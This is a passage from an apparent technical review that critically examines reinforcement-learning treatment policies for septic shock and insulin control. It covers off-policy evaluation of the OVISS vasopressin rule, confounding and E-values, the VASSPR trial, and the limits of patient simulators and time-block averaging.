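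### Building the rule

The OVISS rule makes a much simpler choice than the AI Clinician. Each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock begins, it either recommends starting vasopressin or does not. It does not set a dose or advise when to stop. The state combines fixed facts about the patient, such as age, with 14 measurements that change from hour to hour, including vital signs, laboratory results and organ support.

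Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, criticise this state for leaving out recent trends and earlier treatment. A recovering patient can have the same current readings as one who is getting worse, and the rule then has to recommend the same treatment for both.

The reward combines death in hospital with changes in blood lactate, arterial pressure, an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. According to Murray and colleagues, a death subtracts 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine adds one. The discount factor is 0.99 per hour.

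Kalimouttou and colleagues used data from 14,453 patients. They trained and tuned the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and held back another 628 from the same hospitals for internal validation. For external validation they used 10,217 patients from three other datasets. Of these, 3,056 came from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV), 910 from 208 hospitals across the United States (eICU-CRD), and 6,251 from 18 hospitals in the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) dataset. Murray and colleagues doubt that MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD contain the information needed to identify septic shock reliably under its current definition, so some patients from those two datasets may not have had septic shock.

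### What the rule recommended

The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the external patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. The rule also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were receiving a lower median dose of norepinephrine (0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, or μg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 under clinicians) and had a lower organ failure score (7 out of 24, compared with 9).

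The rule differed from clinicians much more in how many patients it would treat than in how soon it would treat them. Its median start was four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for clinicians, though in the Boston data the rule started an hour later than clinicians did. These medians describe different groups, since the rule's figure includes thousands of patients whom clinicians never treated with vasopressin.

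Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 338 (14%) started the drug in the hour that the rule recommended. If the rule is deterministic, a patient for whom it recommends vasopressin can match it throughout only by starting in that hour. At most 1,671 patients, or 16% of the external patients, can therefore be full matches. These are the 338 and the 1,333 for whom the rule never recommended the drug. The effective sample size for off-policy evaluation cannot exceed 1,671 and could be far smaller, because some of the 1,333 received vasopressin anyway and the remaining patients have unequal weights.

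### The estimated benefit

The rule's average return, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The rule also scored higher on each part of the reward, by 29 points for mortality and 35 for norepinephrine dose. Among the 628 internal validation patients, the overall difference was 15 points (95% confidence interval −48 to 129). A learned rule should fit these patients best because they came from the same hospitals as the training data, but there were too few of them to show whether the rule was better or worse than usual care.

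The points cannot be converted into lives saved. About 41% of the external patients died, so at 20 points per death, preventing every death would gain only about 8 points per patient. The 29-point gain for mortality must therefore use a different scale or count the penalty more than once.

In a separate analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the association with death more directly. They recorded whether the clinicians' action matched the rule's in each hour, then used a regression to compare the odds of death in hospital (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) between care that matched and care that did not. The regression gave extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition, to balance the recorded differences between the groups. Care that matched the rule had an adjusted odds ratio for death of 0.81, with an interval of 0.73 to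 0.91.

If 41% of patients die when care differs from the rule, an odds ratio of 0.81 means that about 36% die when care matches it, a relative reduction of about 12%. ICU Management & Practice (2025) described the result as a 19% relative reduction in mortality, but 19% is the reduction in the odds of death, which overstates the reduction in risk when deaths are this common.

Treatment that matched the rule was also associated with much lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but not with a difference in the odds of mechanical ventilation (1.00). Vasopressin could plausibly protect the kidneys because it may raise the pressure that drives filtration.

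Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested three simple rules, which start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 μg/kg/min, or when blood pressure is still below 65 mmHg at least 12 hours into shock. All three were associated with higher odds of death than clinicians' usual decisions. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin too late to be relevant to current practice. They suggest comparing the learned rule with thresholds such as a lactate of 2 mmol/L, a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 μg/kg/min or a delay of six hours. If one of these did as well, hospitals would have little reason to prefer the more complex learned rule, since a single threshold is far easier to check and explain.

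### Reward weights and discounting

Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards can accumulate over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a death 48 hours from now is 20 × 0.99⁴⁸, or 12.3 points. Thirteen hourly reductions in norepinephrine, starting now, add about the same amount in rewards. Vasopressin raises blood pressure by itself, which lets nurses turn norepinephrine down, so giving the drug increases the reward through this direct effect, whether or not more patients survive.

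When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward equal weight, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights reduce the importance of death further. They propose the opposite check, in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for dying. This would show whether the rule's apparent benefit depends on rewarding lower norepinephrine doses.

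The discount factor had a similar effect. At 0.95, the odds ratio moved from 0.81 to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). Each step is one hour, so the penalty for a death 48 hours away is only 1.7 points at 0.95 and 0.13 at 0.90. Those settings already make the reward mostly short-term, although Murray and colleagues consider that all the tested values, from 0.90 to 0.99, heavily favour long-term outcomes, and they suggest trying 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.7, the rule would be optimised for only about the next three hours. A weaker association with survival is to be expected from a rule trained with so little weight on later deaths, so this result counts less against OVISS than it first appears to.

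The association also lost significance with two-hour steps, which is harder to dismiss. The patients, drug and outcome are the same, and a discount of 0.99 per two-hour step gives slightly more weight to later deaths. Longer steps leave fewer decisions to analyse and record the time of treatment less precisely, so a real effect could have become harder to detect. Even so, a hospital would want the evidence for a treatment rule to hold when analysts change the step length.

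### Confounding by illness and by quality of care

Confounding could have pushed the OVISS estimate in either direction. Sicker patients are more likely to get vasopressin, which can hide a benefit. But an attentive team may add vasopressin early and also start antibiotics promptly and find and drain the source of infection, so its patients would do better even if vasopressin had no effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues list greater vigilance among the possible explanations for their result. Their data did not include the source of infection or when clinicians controlled it, and Murray and colleagues add that appropriate antibiotics and culture results were also missing.

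The definition of matching care creates a further risk of bias. The rule's most influential inputs were time since the onset of shock, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. An untreated patient's care matches the rule until these measurements trigger a recommendation for vasopressin and differs from it afterwards, so a mismatch is partly a marker of more advanced illness. The regression adjusts for recorded severity, but unrecorded severity could still make departing from the rule look dangerous.

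A smaller study illustrates the problem. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25 μg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was associated with 2.27 times the odds of death.

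This protocol conflicts with the OVISS rule, which would start vasopressin below 0.25 in more than half of the patients for whom it recommends the drug. Yet following either one was associated with better survival. Patients whose shock stayed mild may partly explain this, because they never reached the hospital protocol's threshold and never received the drug, and so followed the protocol by default. De Nadal warns that confounding and the timing of treatment could both have biased the result.

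### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An analyst can calculate how strong a factor missing from the records would have to be to explain the result. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does this with a single number. The calculation starts from a risk ratio, the risk of death in one group divided by the risk in the other. For an outcome as common as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio gives a reasonable approximation:

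√0.81 = 0.90

Because this ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it to get 1/0.90 = 1.11. The E-value is then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of at least 1.46 with both the treatment pattern and death, beyond what the regression already adjusts for. The same calculation for the confidence limit nearest to 1 starts from √0.91 = 0.95, which inverts to 1.05 and gives an E-value of about 1.27. A factor that strong could bring the interval to 1, and the data would then be compatible with no benefit.

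Kalimouttou and colleagues write that, to explain the rule's apparent benefit, a confounder would have to increase both adherence to the rule and mortality by more than 45%. But a factor that increased both would make the rule look worse than it is. To create a false benefit, it would have to raise one and lower the other.

The formula comes from a limit on how far one hidden factor can distort a risk ratio:

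largest distortion = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

where a is the strength of its link with treatment and b the strength of its link with death, both as risk ratios. Setting a and b to 1.46 gives 1.11, exactly the distortion needed. The two need not be equal. A factor that doubled the risk of death would need a link with treatment of only 1.25. Delayed antibiotics could have a link of that size if, for example, the delay affected 25% of patients whose care departed from the rule and 20% of those whose care matched it.

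However, that factor could explain the result only in the worst case. With delays in 25% and 20% of patients, the average risks would differ by a factor of 1.25/1.20, or 1.04. A factor of 1.11 would require delays in 100% and 80% of patients. The E-value gives the strength of the weakest single confounder that could account for the association, but many confounders of that strength would not account for it. Several unrecorded factors can also act together, and an attentive team is likely to do many things well.

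Murray and colleagues describe an E-value of 1.46 as moderate robustness but caution that fairly small hidden differences could influence the result. The other OVISS analyses are more fragile. Only the 1.46 in the table comes from the study, and the other E-values were calculated with the same formula. An interval that includes 1 has an E-value of 1 because it is already compatible with no effect, even without confounding.

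| Analysis | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | E-value, estimate | E-value, limit nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| UPMC, adding hospital and intensive-care unit factors | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) | 1.35 | 1 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) | 1.27 | 1 |

A large E-value can also be misleading. The odds ratio of 2.27 in de Nadal's study has an E-value of 2.38, far higher than that of OVISS. But the lower limit of the odds ratio's confidence interval is 1.08, which has an E-value of only 1.24. The estimate looks robust mainly because a small study can produce a large odds ratio by chance.

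### Falsification tests

Another way to look for bias is to repeat the analysis with a substitute outcome or treatment that should show no effect. If an association still appears, something other than a treatment effect must be producing it. The test is informative only if the substitute is subject to the same hidden influences as the original.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour as their substitute outcome. Matching the rule should not affect this, and they found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But better antibiotics or milder illness would not affect it either, because they change whether patients die without changing whether the hour is odd or even. The study could pass this test despite severe confounding, so the test mainly checks for errors in the data or the code. An outcome that occurred before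 the vasopressin decision, such as organ damage, would be more revealing, because unmeasured severity could affect it but the later treatment could not.

The substitute treatment was to start vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began. Following this schedule also had no significant association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). Hidden factors such as attentive care could well influence how closely clinicians follow the schedule, which makes it a better test for confounding. But vasopressin at two hours is a real treatment, and if earlier vasopressin generally saves lives, this schedule should have shown some benefit. The null result is therefore reassuring about bias only if we assume that starting everyone early has no effect, and under that assumption the study does not support earlier vasopressin for everyone.

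### Bounds on a policy's value

E-values apply to an association between treatment and outcome. Analysts can also bound the value of a policy by assuming that hidden factors changed the odds of each treatment decision by no more than a chosen amount. They then find the weights allowed by this assumption that give the lowest and highest estimates of that value.

Suppose clinicians give the target treatment to half of all patients, and half of those who receive it survive. Each patient who receives it has a weight of 2, and weighted importance sampling estimates survival at 50%. Now suppose unrecorded factors could have multiplied or divided the odds of treatment by up to 1.5. Each patient's true probability of treatment then lies between 40% and 60%, and each weight lies between 1.67 and 2.5. Estimated survival is 40% if the survivors have the lowest weight and the patients who died have the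 highest, and 60% if the weights are reversed.

The range widens quickly because the weights multiply over successive decisions. If the same uncertainty applies to two decisions, survival could be anywhere from 31% to 69%, and with five decisions the range is 12% to 88%. A rule that makes a new choice every hour for up to 120 hours would soon have bounds too wide to be useful. An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming that hidden factors mattered at only a few decisions, but that assumption needs a clinical justification that can't come from the records alone.

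### The VASSPR trial

Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compared two thresholds for starting vasopressin. Nurses started it when the combined dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine, depending on the strategy. Both thresholds were within the range of usual care.

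The researchers randomly assigned each hospital one of the two strategies for its first month, and the hospital switched strategies every month after that. The two groups were therefore treated in the same hospitals and seasons, and a patient's group did not depend on the severity of their illness or the skill of their doctors. The trial enrolled every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock. Electronic order forms offered the assigned threshold by default, but clinicians could choose another threshold or leave vasopressin out. The researchers analysed patients in their assigned group whatever treatment they received. Excluding patients whose treatment departed from the plan would have reintroduced confounding, since clinicians may depart from it for the sickest patients.

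According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), the trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, and its results appeared in *JAMA*. The researchers found no significant difference in survival over 28 days, and other measures of recovery were also similar. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the lower threshold, but the researchers judged that this did not meaningfully affect patients' outcomes. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) gives the same numbers of patients and hospitals.

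PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, an entry in a database of pragmatic trials, lists the planned sample of 2,050 patients. Peltan and colleagues based that estimate on a cautious 16 months of enrolment and calculated that it would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients, the detectable difference shrinks from 5.4 percentage points to roughly 4, if the extra patients add information in the usual way.

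The odds ratio of 0.81 that OVISS associated with its rule would lower a mortality of 33% by about 4.5 points. VASSPR was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a benefit of that size, provided that the lower threshold produced all of it. A smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the effect was zero. The confidence interval shows how large a benefit or harm remains possible.

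How much treatment differed between the groups matters just as much. Some patients never reached even the lower threshold. In the planning estimate, they made up about 30% of the sample, so a 5.4-point difference in mortality overall would have required a fall of nearly 8 points among the rest. Clinicians could also depart from the assigned strategy, which would further reduce the difference between the groups. If an earlier start reduced mortality by 5 points but the assignment changed treatment in only half of the patients, the groups would differ by 2.5 points, less than the trial could reliably detect. The protocol therefore tracks the highest dose of other vasopressors patients needed and the proportion who received vasopressin.

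### A fixed threshold and an individual rule

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, and neither of the trial's strategies closely resembles it. In the external records, the middle half of the rule's recommendations to start vasopressin came at norepinephrine doses between 0.08 and 0.45 μg/kg/min, so a quarter would fall below VASSPR's lower threshold and another quarter above the higher one. The rule also uses lactate, organ failure and time since the onset of shock, which are not part of VASSPR's thresholds.

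A rule that sets the timing for each patient can help even when the same change for everyone does not. Suppose starting early lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 4 points in the other half. A trial of early against late treatment would find no average difference, but a rule that started early only in the patients who benefit would lower mortality by 2 points compared with treating everyone early or everyone late. VASSPR's average result does not rule this out.

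This defence of OVISS has limits. The rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, so any advantage over a general policy of early use would have to come largely from choosing the right hour. The evidence for that choice is thin, since only 338 patients started vasopressin when the rule recommended it. The records would also have to contain enough information to distinguish patients who benefit from those who don't. OVISS found an overall association with lower mortality, which is not evidence that the rule can make that distinction.

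The trial does weaken the more general argument that hospitals should start vasopressin sooner. Before VASSPR, the lower dose thresholds in the OVISS recommendations seemed to agree with other observational studies. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* describes a review in which earlier use was associated with lower mortality in observational studies, while randomised trials showed only less need for kidney replacement therapy. VASSPR fits the same pattern. One explanation is that vigilant care improved survival in the observational studies and also happened to include early vasopressin, although differences in patients and thresholds could also contribute.

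Researchers could check the estimation method more directly by applying the OVISS analysis to VASSPR's two thresholds in older records and seeing whether it also finds little difference in mortality. A large apparent benefit from the lower threshold would suggest that the records or the adjustments were misleading. Agreement with the trial would make the method more credible for vasopressin, but the OVISS rule would still need a randomised trial against usual care.

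## Testing treatment policies on simulated patients

A randomised trial can take years, and any flaw in the policy can harm its patients. Researchers can first run the policy on simulated patients, count the deaths or dangerous blood sugar levels, and repeat the test thousands of times. Unlike off-policy evaluation, this measures the policy's return directly, but only for the simulated patients. How far the result applies to real patients depends on how the designers built the simulator.

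### Physiological equations and hospital records

Some designers simulate patients with equations for physiological processes, such as the movement of glucose out of the blood. They set the equations' parameters from measurements, such as glucose levels after a test meal. The equations can predict the effect of a dose that no hospital patient has received. The prediction may be wrong, but experts can inspect the equations behind it and test them in experiments.

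Other designers fit a simulator to hospital records. They sort patients' conditions into states and count what happened next:

P(s′|s,a) = C(s,a,s′) / C(s,a)

where C(s,a) is the number of times patients in state s received treatment a, and C(s,a,s′) is the number of times they then moved to state s′. If nobody in state s received the treatment, the formula gives 0/0, and the designer has to exclude the treatment or invent an outcome for it.

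The counts also carry over any confounding in the records. Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state, and clinicians give a drug to the 40 who look sickest at the bedside. Of those 40 patients, 24 survive, as do 54 of the other 60. The simulator will give treated patients a 60% chance of survival and untreated patients 90%, even if the drug improved every treated patient's chances. A policy trained in this simulator learns to withhold the drug, and a test in the same simulator also favors withholding it. Simulating more patients reduces the random error in that result but not the bias.

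### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas supplies insulin through closed-loop control, in which software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Developers often test this software on a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova that simulates patients with physiological equations.

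The simulator calculates a virtual patient's blood glucose over time from their physiological parameters, carbohydrate intake and insulin. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, it has 13 differential equations for glucose, insulin and glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose), and 36 parameters for each patient. Its 300 virtual patients are 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The designers drew the patients' parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes, and also modelled errors in the sensor and the pump. A 2012 review, *Diabetes Technology*, reports that the simulator can simulate 24 hours of closed-loop control in under two seconds.

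According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of closed-loop insulin control. A developer can therefore test control software in simulation instead of on animals, but still needs a human trial. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes a somewhat wider acceptance, for preclinical trials of "certain insulin treatments", and gives insulin analogues and glucose sensors as further examples.

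Many papers simply call the simulator "FDA-approved", which can suggest that the agency vouched for its predictions in general. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* credits the simulator with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". That study, like much reinforcement learning research on glucose control, used Simglucose, an open-source Python version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients. The FDA's decision concerned the original simulator, so users of another version need their own evidence that it behaves the same way.

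The original simulator has also needed correction. Its 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), the most immediate danger of too much insulin. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2013 version addressed this by changing how insulin acts at low glucose levels and adding the body's glucagon response. Both versions gave the same glucose curve for a meal at breakfast and at dinner because they left out the variation in insulin sensitivity over the day. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added this variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), which they said extended the simulator's "domain of validity" from one meal to one day. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022), the simulator still left out exercise, which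 can cause hypoglycaemia.

### Time in range and hypoglycaemia

Time in range is the percentage of time that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L). Readings below 70 mg/dL count as hypoglycaemia, and diabetes trials usually also report time below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L), which is more dangerous. Researchers need these separate measures because time in range doesn't show whether glucose was too high or too low, or by how much. If a policy achieves 95% time in range over 48 hours, the patient spends 2.4 hours outside the range. Those hours might be at 190 mg/dL, which does little immediate harm, or at 40 mg/dL, which can cause seizures.

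A reward can hide the same difference. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) scored glucose with a risk index and multiplied rewards inside the target range by ten. Under their formula, each 10-minute step earns about 51 points at the ideal level and loses only 19 at 40 mg/dL, so one hour at the ideal level offsets more than two and a half hours at 40 mg/dL. They also subtracted 10,000 points and ended the episode if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL, but those limits are far beyond the levels at which harm begins.

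### ICU-Sepsis

The ICU-Sepsis simulator applies the counting formula to the records of about 17,000 patients. Choudhary and colleagues estimated that clinicians' decisions give a survival probability of 0.78, no better than random treatment. The five standard reinforcement learning algorithms they trained in the simulator reached between 0.79 and 0.86, but needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients before their scores settled. The benchmark therefore compares how algorithms learn with an almost unlimited supply of patients, which no hospital has.

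The best score depends on how rare a treatment the designers allow. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered the number of recorded uses a treatment needed in a state from 20 to five, the best score rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Among the real patients, 77% survived. The average stay under the best policy also grew to 24.8 four-hour steps, compared with 13.3 in the records. The researchers suggest that the policy was exploiting rare treatments that happened to precede good outcomes.

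In a simplified example, 77% of patients in a state survive whatever treatment they receive. If clinicians used one treatment five times, the chance that all five patients survived is 0.77⁵, or 27%. Among ten such treatments, there is a 96% chance that at least one has no deaths, and the simulator will show it as a certain cure. If clinicians used each treatment 20 times, that 96% chance falls to about 5%. Requiring at least 20 uses therefore removes most of these false cures, but it doesn't correct for confounding, which can affect common treatments just as much.

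Because the simulator has a limited number of states, software can calculate its outcomes exactly. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, found that the survival probability is 0.633 under the worst policy and 0.875 under the best. Under any policy, at least 52.7% of simulated patients would have low blood pressure at some point. These limits apply to the simulator's transition table and do not show what treatment can achieve in a real hospital.

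Gross also trained a neural network that matched the best score and tested which measurements influenced its choices. The fluid dose in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross warns that the network may be following a simple pattern of past doses instead of responding to the patient's condition. Another possible explanation is that the network receives only one fixed set of measurements for each state, so it can identify the state from almost any distinctive value and output the best treatment it has memorised. In either case, the network could fail with real patients, whose measurements vary continuously, and its perfect score in the simulator would not reveal this.

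### EpiCare

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates patients with invented diseases, without using physiological equations or patient records. The benchmark generates each disease from a random seed. By default, a disease has 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms. Each treatment works in only a few states, and states can produce similar symptoms, so the policy has to infer which state the patient is in. An episode ends when the patient goes into remission, when any symptom becomes extreme (an adverse event), or after eight treatments.

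The reward adds points for remission and subtracts them for adverse events, symptoms and the cost of treatment, with a maximum return of 100. Hargrave and colleagues also report remission and adverse events separately. They compare each learned policy with a simulated standard of care, which has access to each treatment's average effectiveness but not to the patient's hidden state.

When trained on records of 131,072 simulated trial patients for each of eight diseases, four learning methods had higher returns than the standard of care. The best was conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. A deep Q-network, which lacks this safeguard, had higher returns than implicit Q-learning but caused more adverse events. The smallest dataset with which any method beat the standard of care had 2,048 patients. The largest real trial of this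 type, in which researchers randomise patients again at successive treatment decisions, had 2,876 patients, and most clinical trials have hundreds.

Returns also depended on the source of the training data. For one disease, conservative Q-learning averaged a return of 79.4 when trained on data from a randomised trial and 54.3 when trained on data from standard-of-care treatment. The deep Q-network's average return fell from 77.0 to −59.6. Hospital records resemble the standard-of-care data more than the trial data.

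EpiCare can also test the off-policy estimators, because running the policy in the simulator shows its true return. The table gives each estimator's root-mean-square error in points of return.

| Estimator | Policy that imitates the data | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.3 | 56.0 |
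| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 6.7 | 46.9 |
| Outcome model | 12.3 | 106.4 |

The estimators were fairly accurate for a policy that copied existing care and unreliable for the policy that improved on it most. Each estimator had data from 131,072 test patients, so a shortage of records does not explain the errors. Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder and regard their results as an upper limit on real performance. That is plausible but unproven, because real diseases have regularities that a random generator lacks. The errors would probably be smaller for a policy that stays closer to clinicians' decisions, such as the diuretic policy that kept nearly half of its effective sample.

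### How averaging reverses cause and effect

Clinicians act at irregular times, but most algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals. Researchers therefore usually divide records into fixed time blocks and average the measurements and doses in each one. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed did this in some form. Most sepsis studies use 4-hour blocks, according to Sun and Tang's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026).

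Frost and colleagues searched data from 12,238 intensive-care patients receiving continuous insulin for cases in which a clinician had apparently reacted to a glucose reading. They found 39,342 pairs in which a reading above 10 mmol/L came before an increase in insulin, with a median gap of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 pairs, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L came before insulin was reduced or stopped, with a median gap of eight minutes.

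The researchers divided the records into blocks and paired the average dose in each block with the average glucose in the previous block. This method is recommended because it keeps readings taken after a dose from being treated as reasons for that dose. But it fails when a reading and the dose given in response are in the same block.

For example, a patient's glucose might average 7.5 mmol/L between 08:00 and 12:00, with insulin running at 2 units an hour. At 13:00 the glucose reaches 14.0, and at 13:14 a nurse doubles the insulin rate. Two later readings, of 12.1 and 9.9, show that the treatment is working. In the 12:00–16:00 block, the average glucose is 12.0 and the average insulin rate is 3.4 units an hour. The algorithm pairs that insulin rate with the earlier glucose level of 7.5 and treats 12.0 as the result.

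| | Glucose before | Change in insulin | Glucose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 14.0 | 2 to 4 units an hour | 9.9 |
| What the algorithm receives | 7.5 | 2 to 3.4 units an hour | 12.0 |

The records now seem to show that a clinician increased insulin for a patient with normal glucose, and that glucose then rose. An algorithm that imitates the clinician could learn to give insulin to patients who don't need it, while one that learns from outcomes could learn to predict that insulin raises glucose. Pairing the dose with glucose from its own block would not solve the problem, because the average of 12.0 includes two readings that the dose had already affected.

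Because the gaps between readings and responses were short, more than 70% of all the pairs fell within one block and were therefore reversed. The share rose with the length of the block. A reading and a response 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour block and a 94% chance with 4-hour blocks.

Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose. For example, readings of 3.2, 7.0 and 9.6 mmol/L average 6.6, which is normal even though the first reading is hypoglycaemic. In other blocks, averaging made several separate changes in insulin look like one decision.

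### A trial on virtual patients

The records could show that averaging distorts the data, but not whether it harms the resulting policies. To test this, Frost and colleagues modified Simglucose so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. In place of a clinician, they used a reinforcement learning policy from partway through its training, with 70% to 80% of its best performance, so that other policies would have room to improve on it.

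The researchers used 18 of the 30 virtual patients for training, six for validation and six for the final test, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children in each group. The simulated clinician's decisions produced 10 million steps of data, which were prepared in four ways. One dataset kept the original timing, and another treated every 10-minute step as a separate decision. The other two used averages over two and four hours. The researchers trained three methods 50 times each on every dataset: conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and a policy that imitates the clinician.

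For the dataset with the original timing, they changed the learning target to take account of the gap between decisions:

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where Δt is the number of 10-minute steps until the next decision, r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state at that decision. With γ at 0.99, the next state's value counts for 0.99 after 10 minutes and 0.94 after an hour. The usual formula discounts both by the same amount.

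With the original timing, both forms of Q-learning did substantially better than the simulated clinician. Performance fell with 10-minute decisions, and fell further with 2-hour and then 4-hour averages. Every policy trained on 4-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same method trained on the original timing. On the clinical measures, only policies trained on the original timing consistently both increased time in range and reduced the rate of episodes that ended early because of extreme glucose. When the imitating policy learned from averaged data, nearly all of its episodes ended early.

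Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the problem. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies trained on averaged data achieved. Their actual returns matched or fell below the simulated clinician's. Frost and colleagues had averaged the evaluation data in the same way as the training data, so it contained the same false sequences that had misled the policies. A hospital that saw only the predicted returns could have approved a trial of a policy worse than its current care.

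The estimates for Q-learning were reasonably accurate with both the original timing and 10-minute decisions. This suggests that the evaluation errors came from averaging rather than from regular timing. But the policies trained on 10-minute decisions relied on frequent chances to correct a dose. In the test, two hours could pass before the next decision, which is long enough for an excessive dose to become dangerous.

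### How far the Frost result extends

The reversed pairs come from real intensive-care records, while the loss of performance was measured on six virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The simulator does not represent the other illnesses and treatments that often affect glucose in intensive-care patients on insulin. The 50 training runs show how much the results vary with randomness in training, but they do not make up for the small number of test patients.

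Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the random timing is another limitation. In their simulation, the wait for the next decision does not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Long waits would be less dangerous under a policy that could choose to act early in an emergency, so the simulation could overstate the harm. It could also understate the harm, because a quick response in real records is a sign of severity, and averaging the records removes that information.

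Frost and colleagues tested only methods that learn without a model of how patients change. The AI Clinician used such a model, so the 60% loss doesn't apply directly to it, although its 4-hour blocks can distort the data behind the model in similar ways. How often cause and effect are reversed also depends on how quickly clinicians respond, so the figure for insulin may not hold for fluids or vasopressors. The clinical endpoints did not include time below 70 mg/dL, so the trial does not show how much ordinary hypoglycaemia each policy caused.

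### Which claims a simulator can support

A simulator is most useful for finding failures. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists conditions that are too rare or dangerous to create in a clinical study, including lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals the patient forgets to enter. If a policy gives too much insulin when sensor data is lost, its developers can investigate that fault before anyone wears the device. Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulator may lack a condition that would make the policy fail. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance "does not guarantee" good performance in patients.

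Simulators can also support useful comparisons between methods when they contain the features that matter to the comparison. Frost and colleagues needed irregular decisions, a plausible response to insulin and a known true return, and their simulator had all three. Their result is good evidence that averaging can ruin both a policy and its evaluation, although the size of the loss may differ in hospitals. Similarly, EpiCare shows that common estimators can fail badly even with plenty of data. Neither simulation could establish that conservative Q-learning is the best method for a particular disease.

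A simulator can reliably predict how many patients will benefit only if it has already made accurate predictions for similar patients, treatments, outcomes and periods of time. Evidence supports the later UVA/Padova version's predictions of glucose over a day of meals, but that evidence does not extend to a week that includes exercise. A patient simulator has to be checked against patients because medicine has no equivalent of the test cluster that engineers can use to check a workload simulator.

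For sepsis, one such check would be to predict the result of a randomised trial before seeing it. ICU-Sepsis could not be used this way for VASSPR because it combines all vasopressors into a single dose, so it cannot distinguish starting vasopressin early from giving more norepinephrine.

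## Checking treatment recommendations against named clinical hazards

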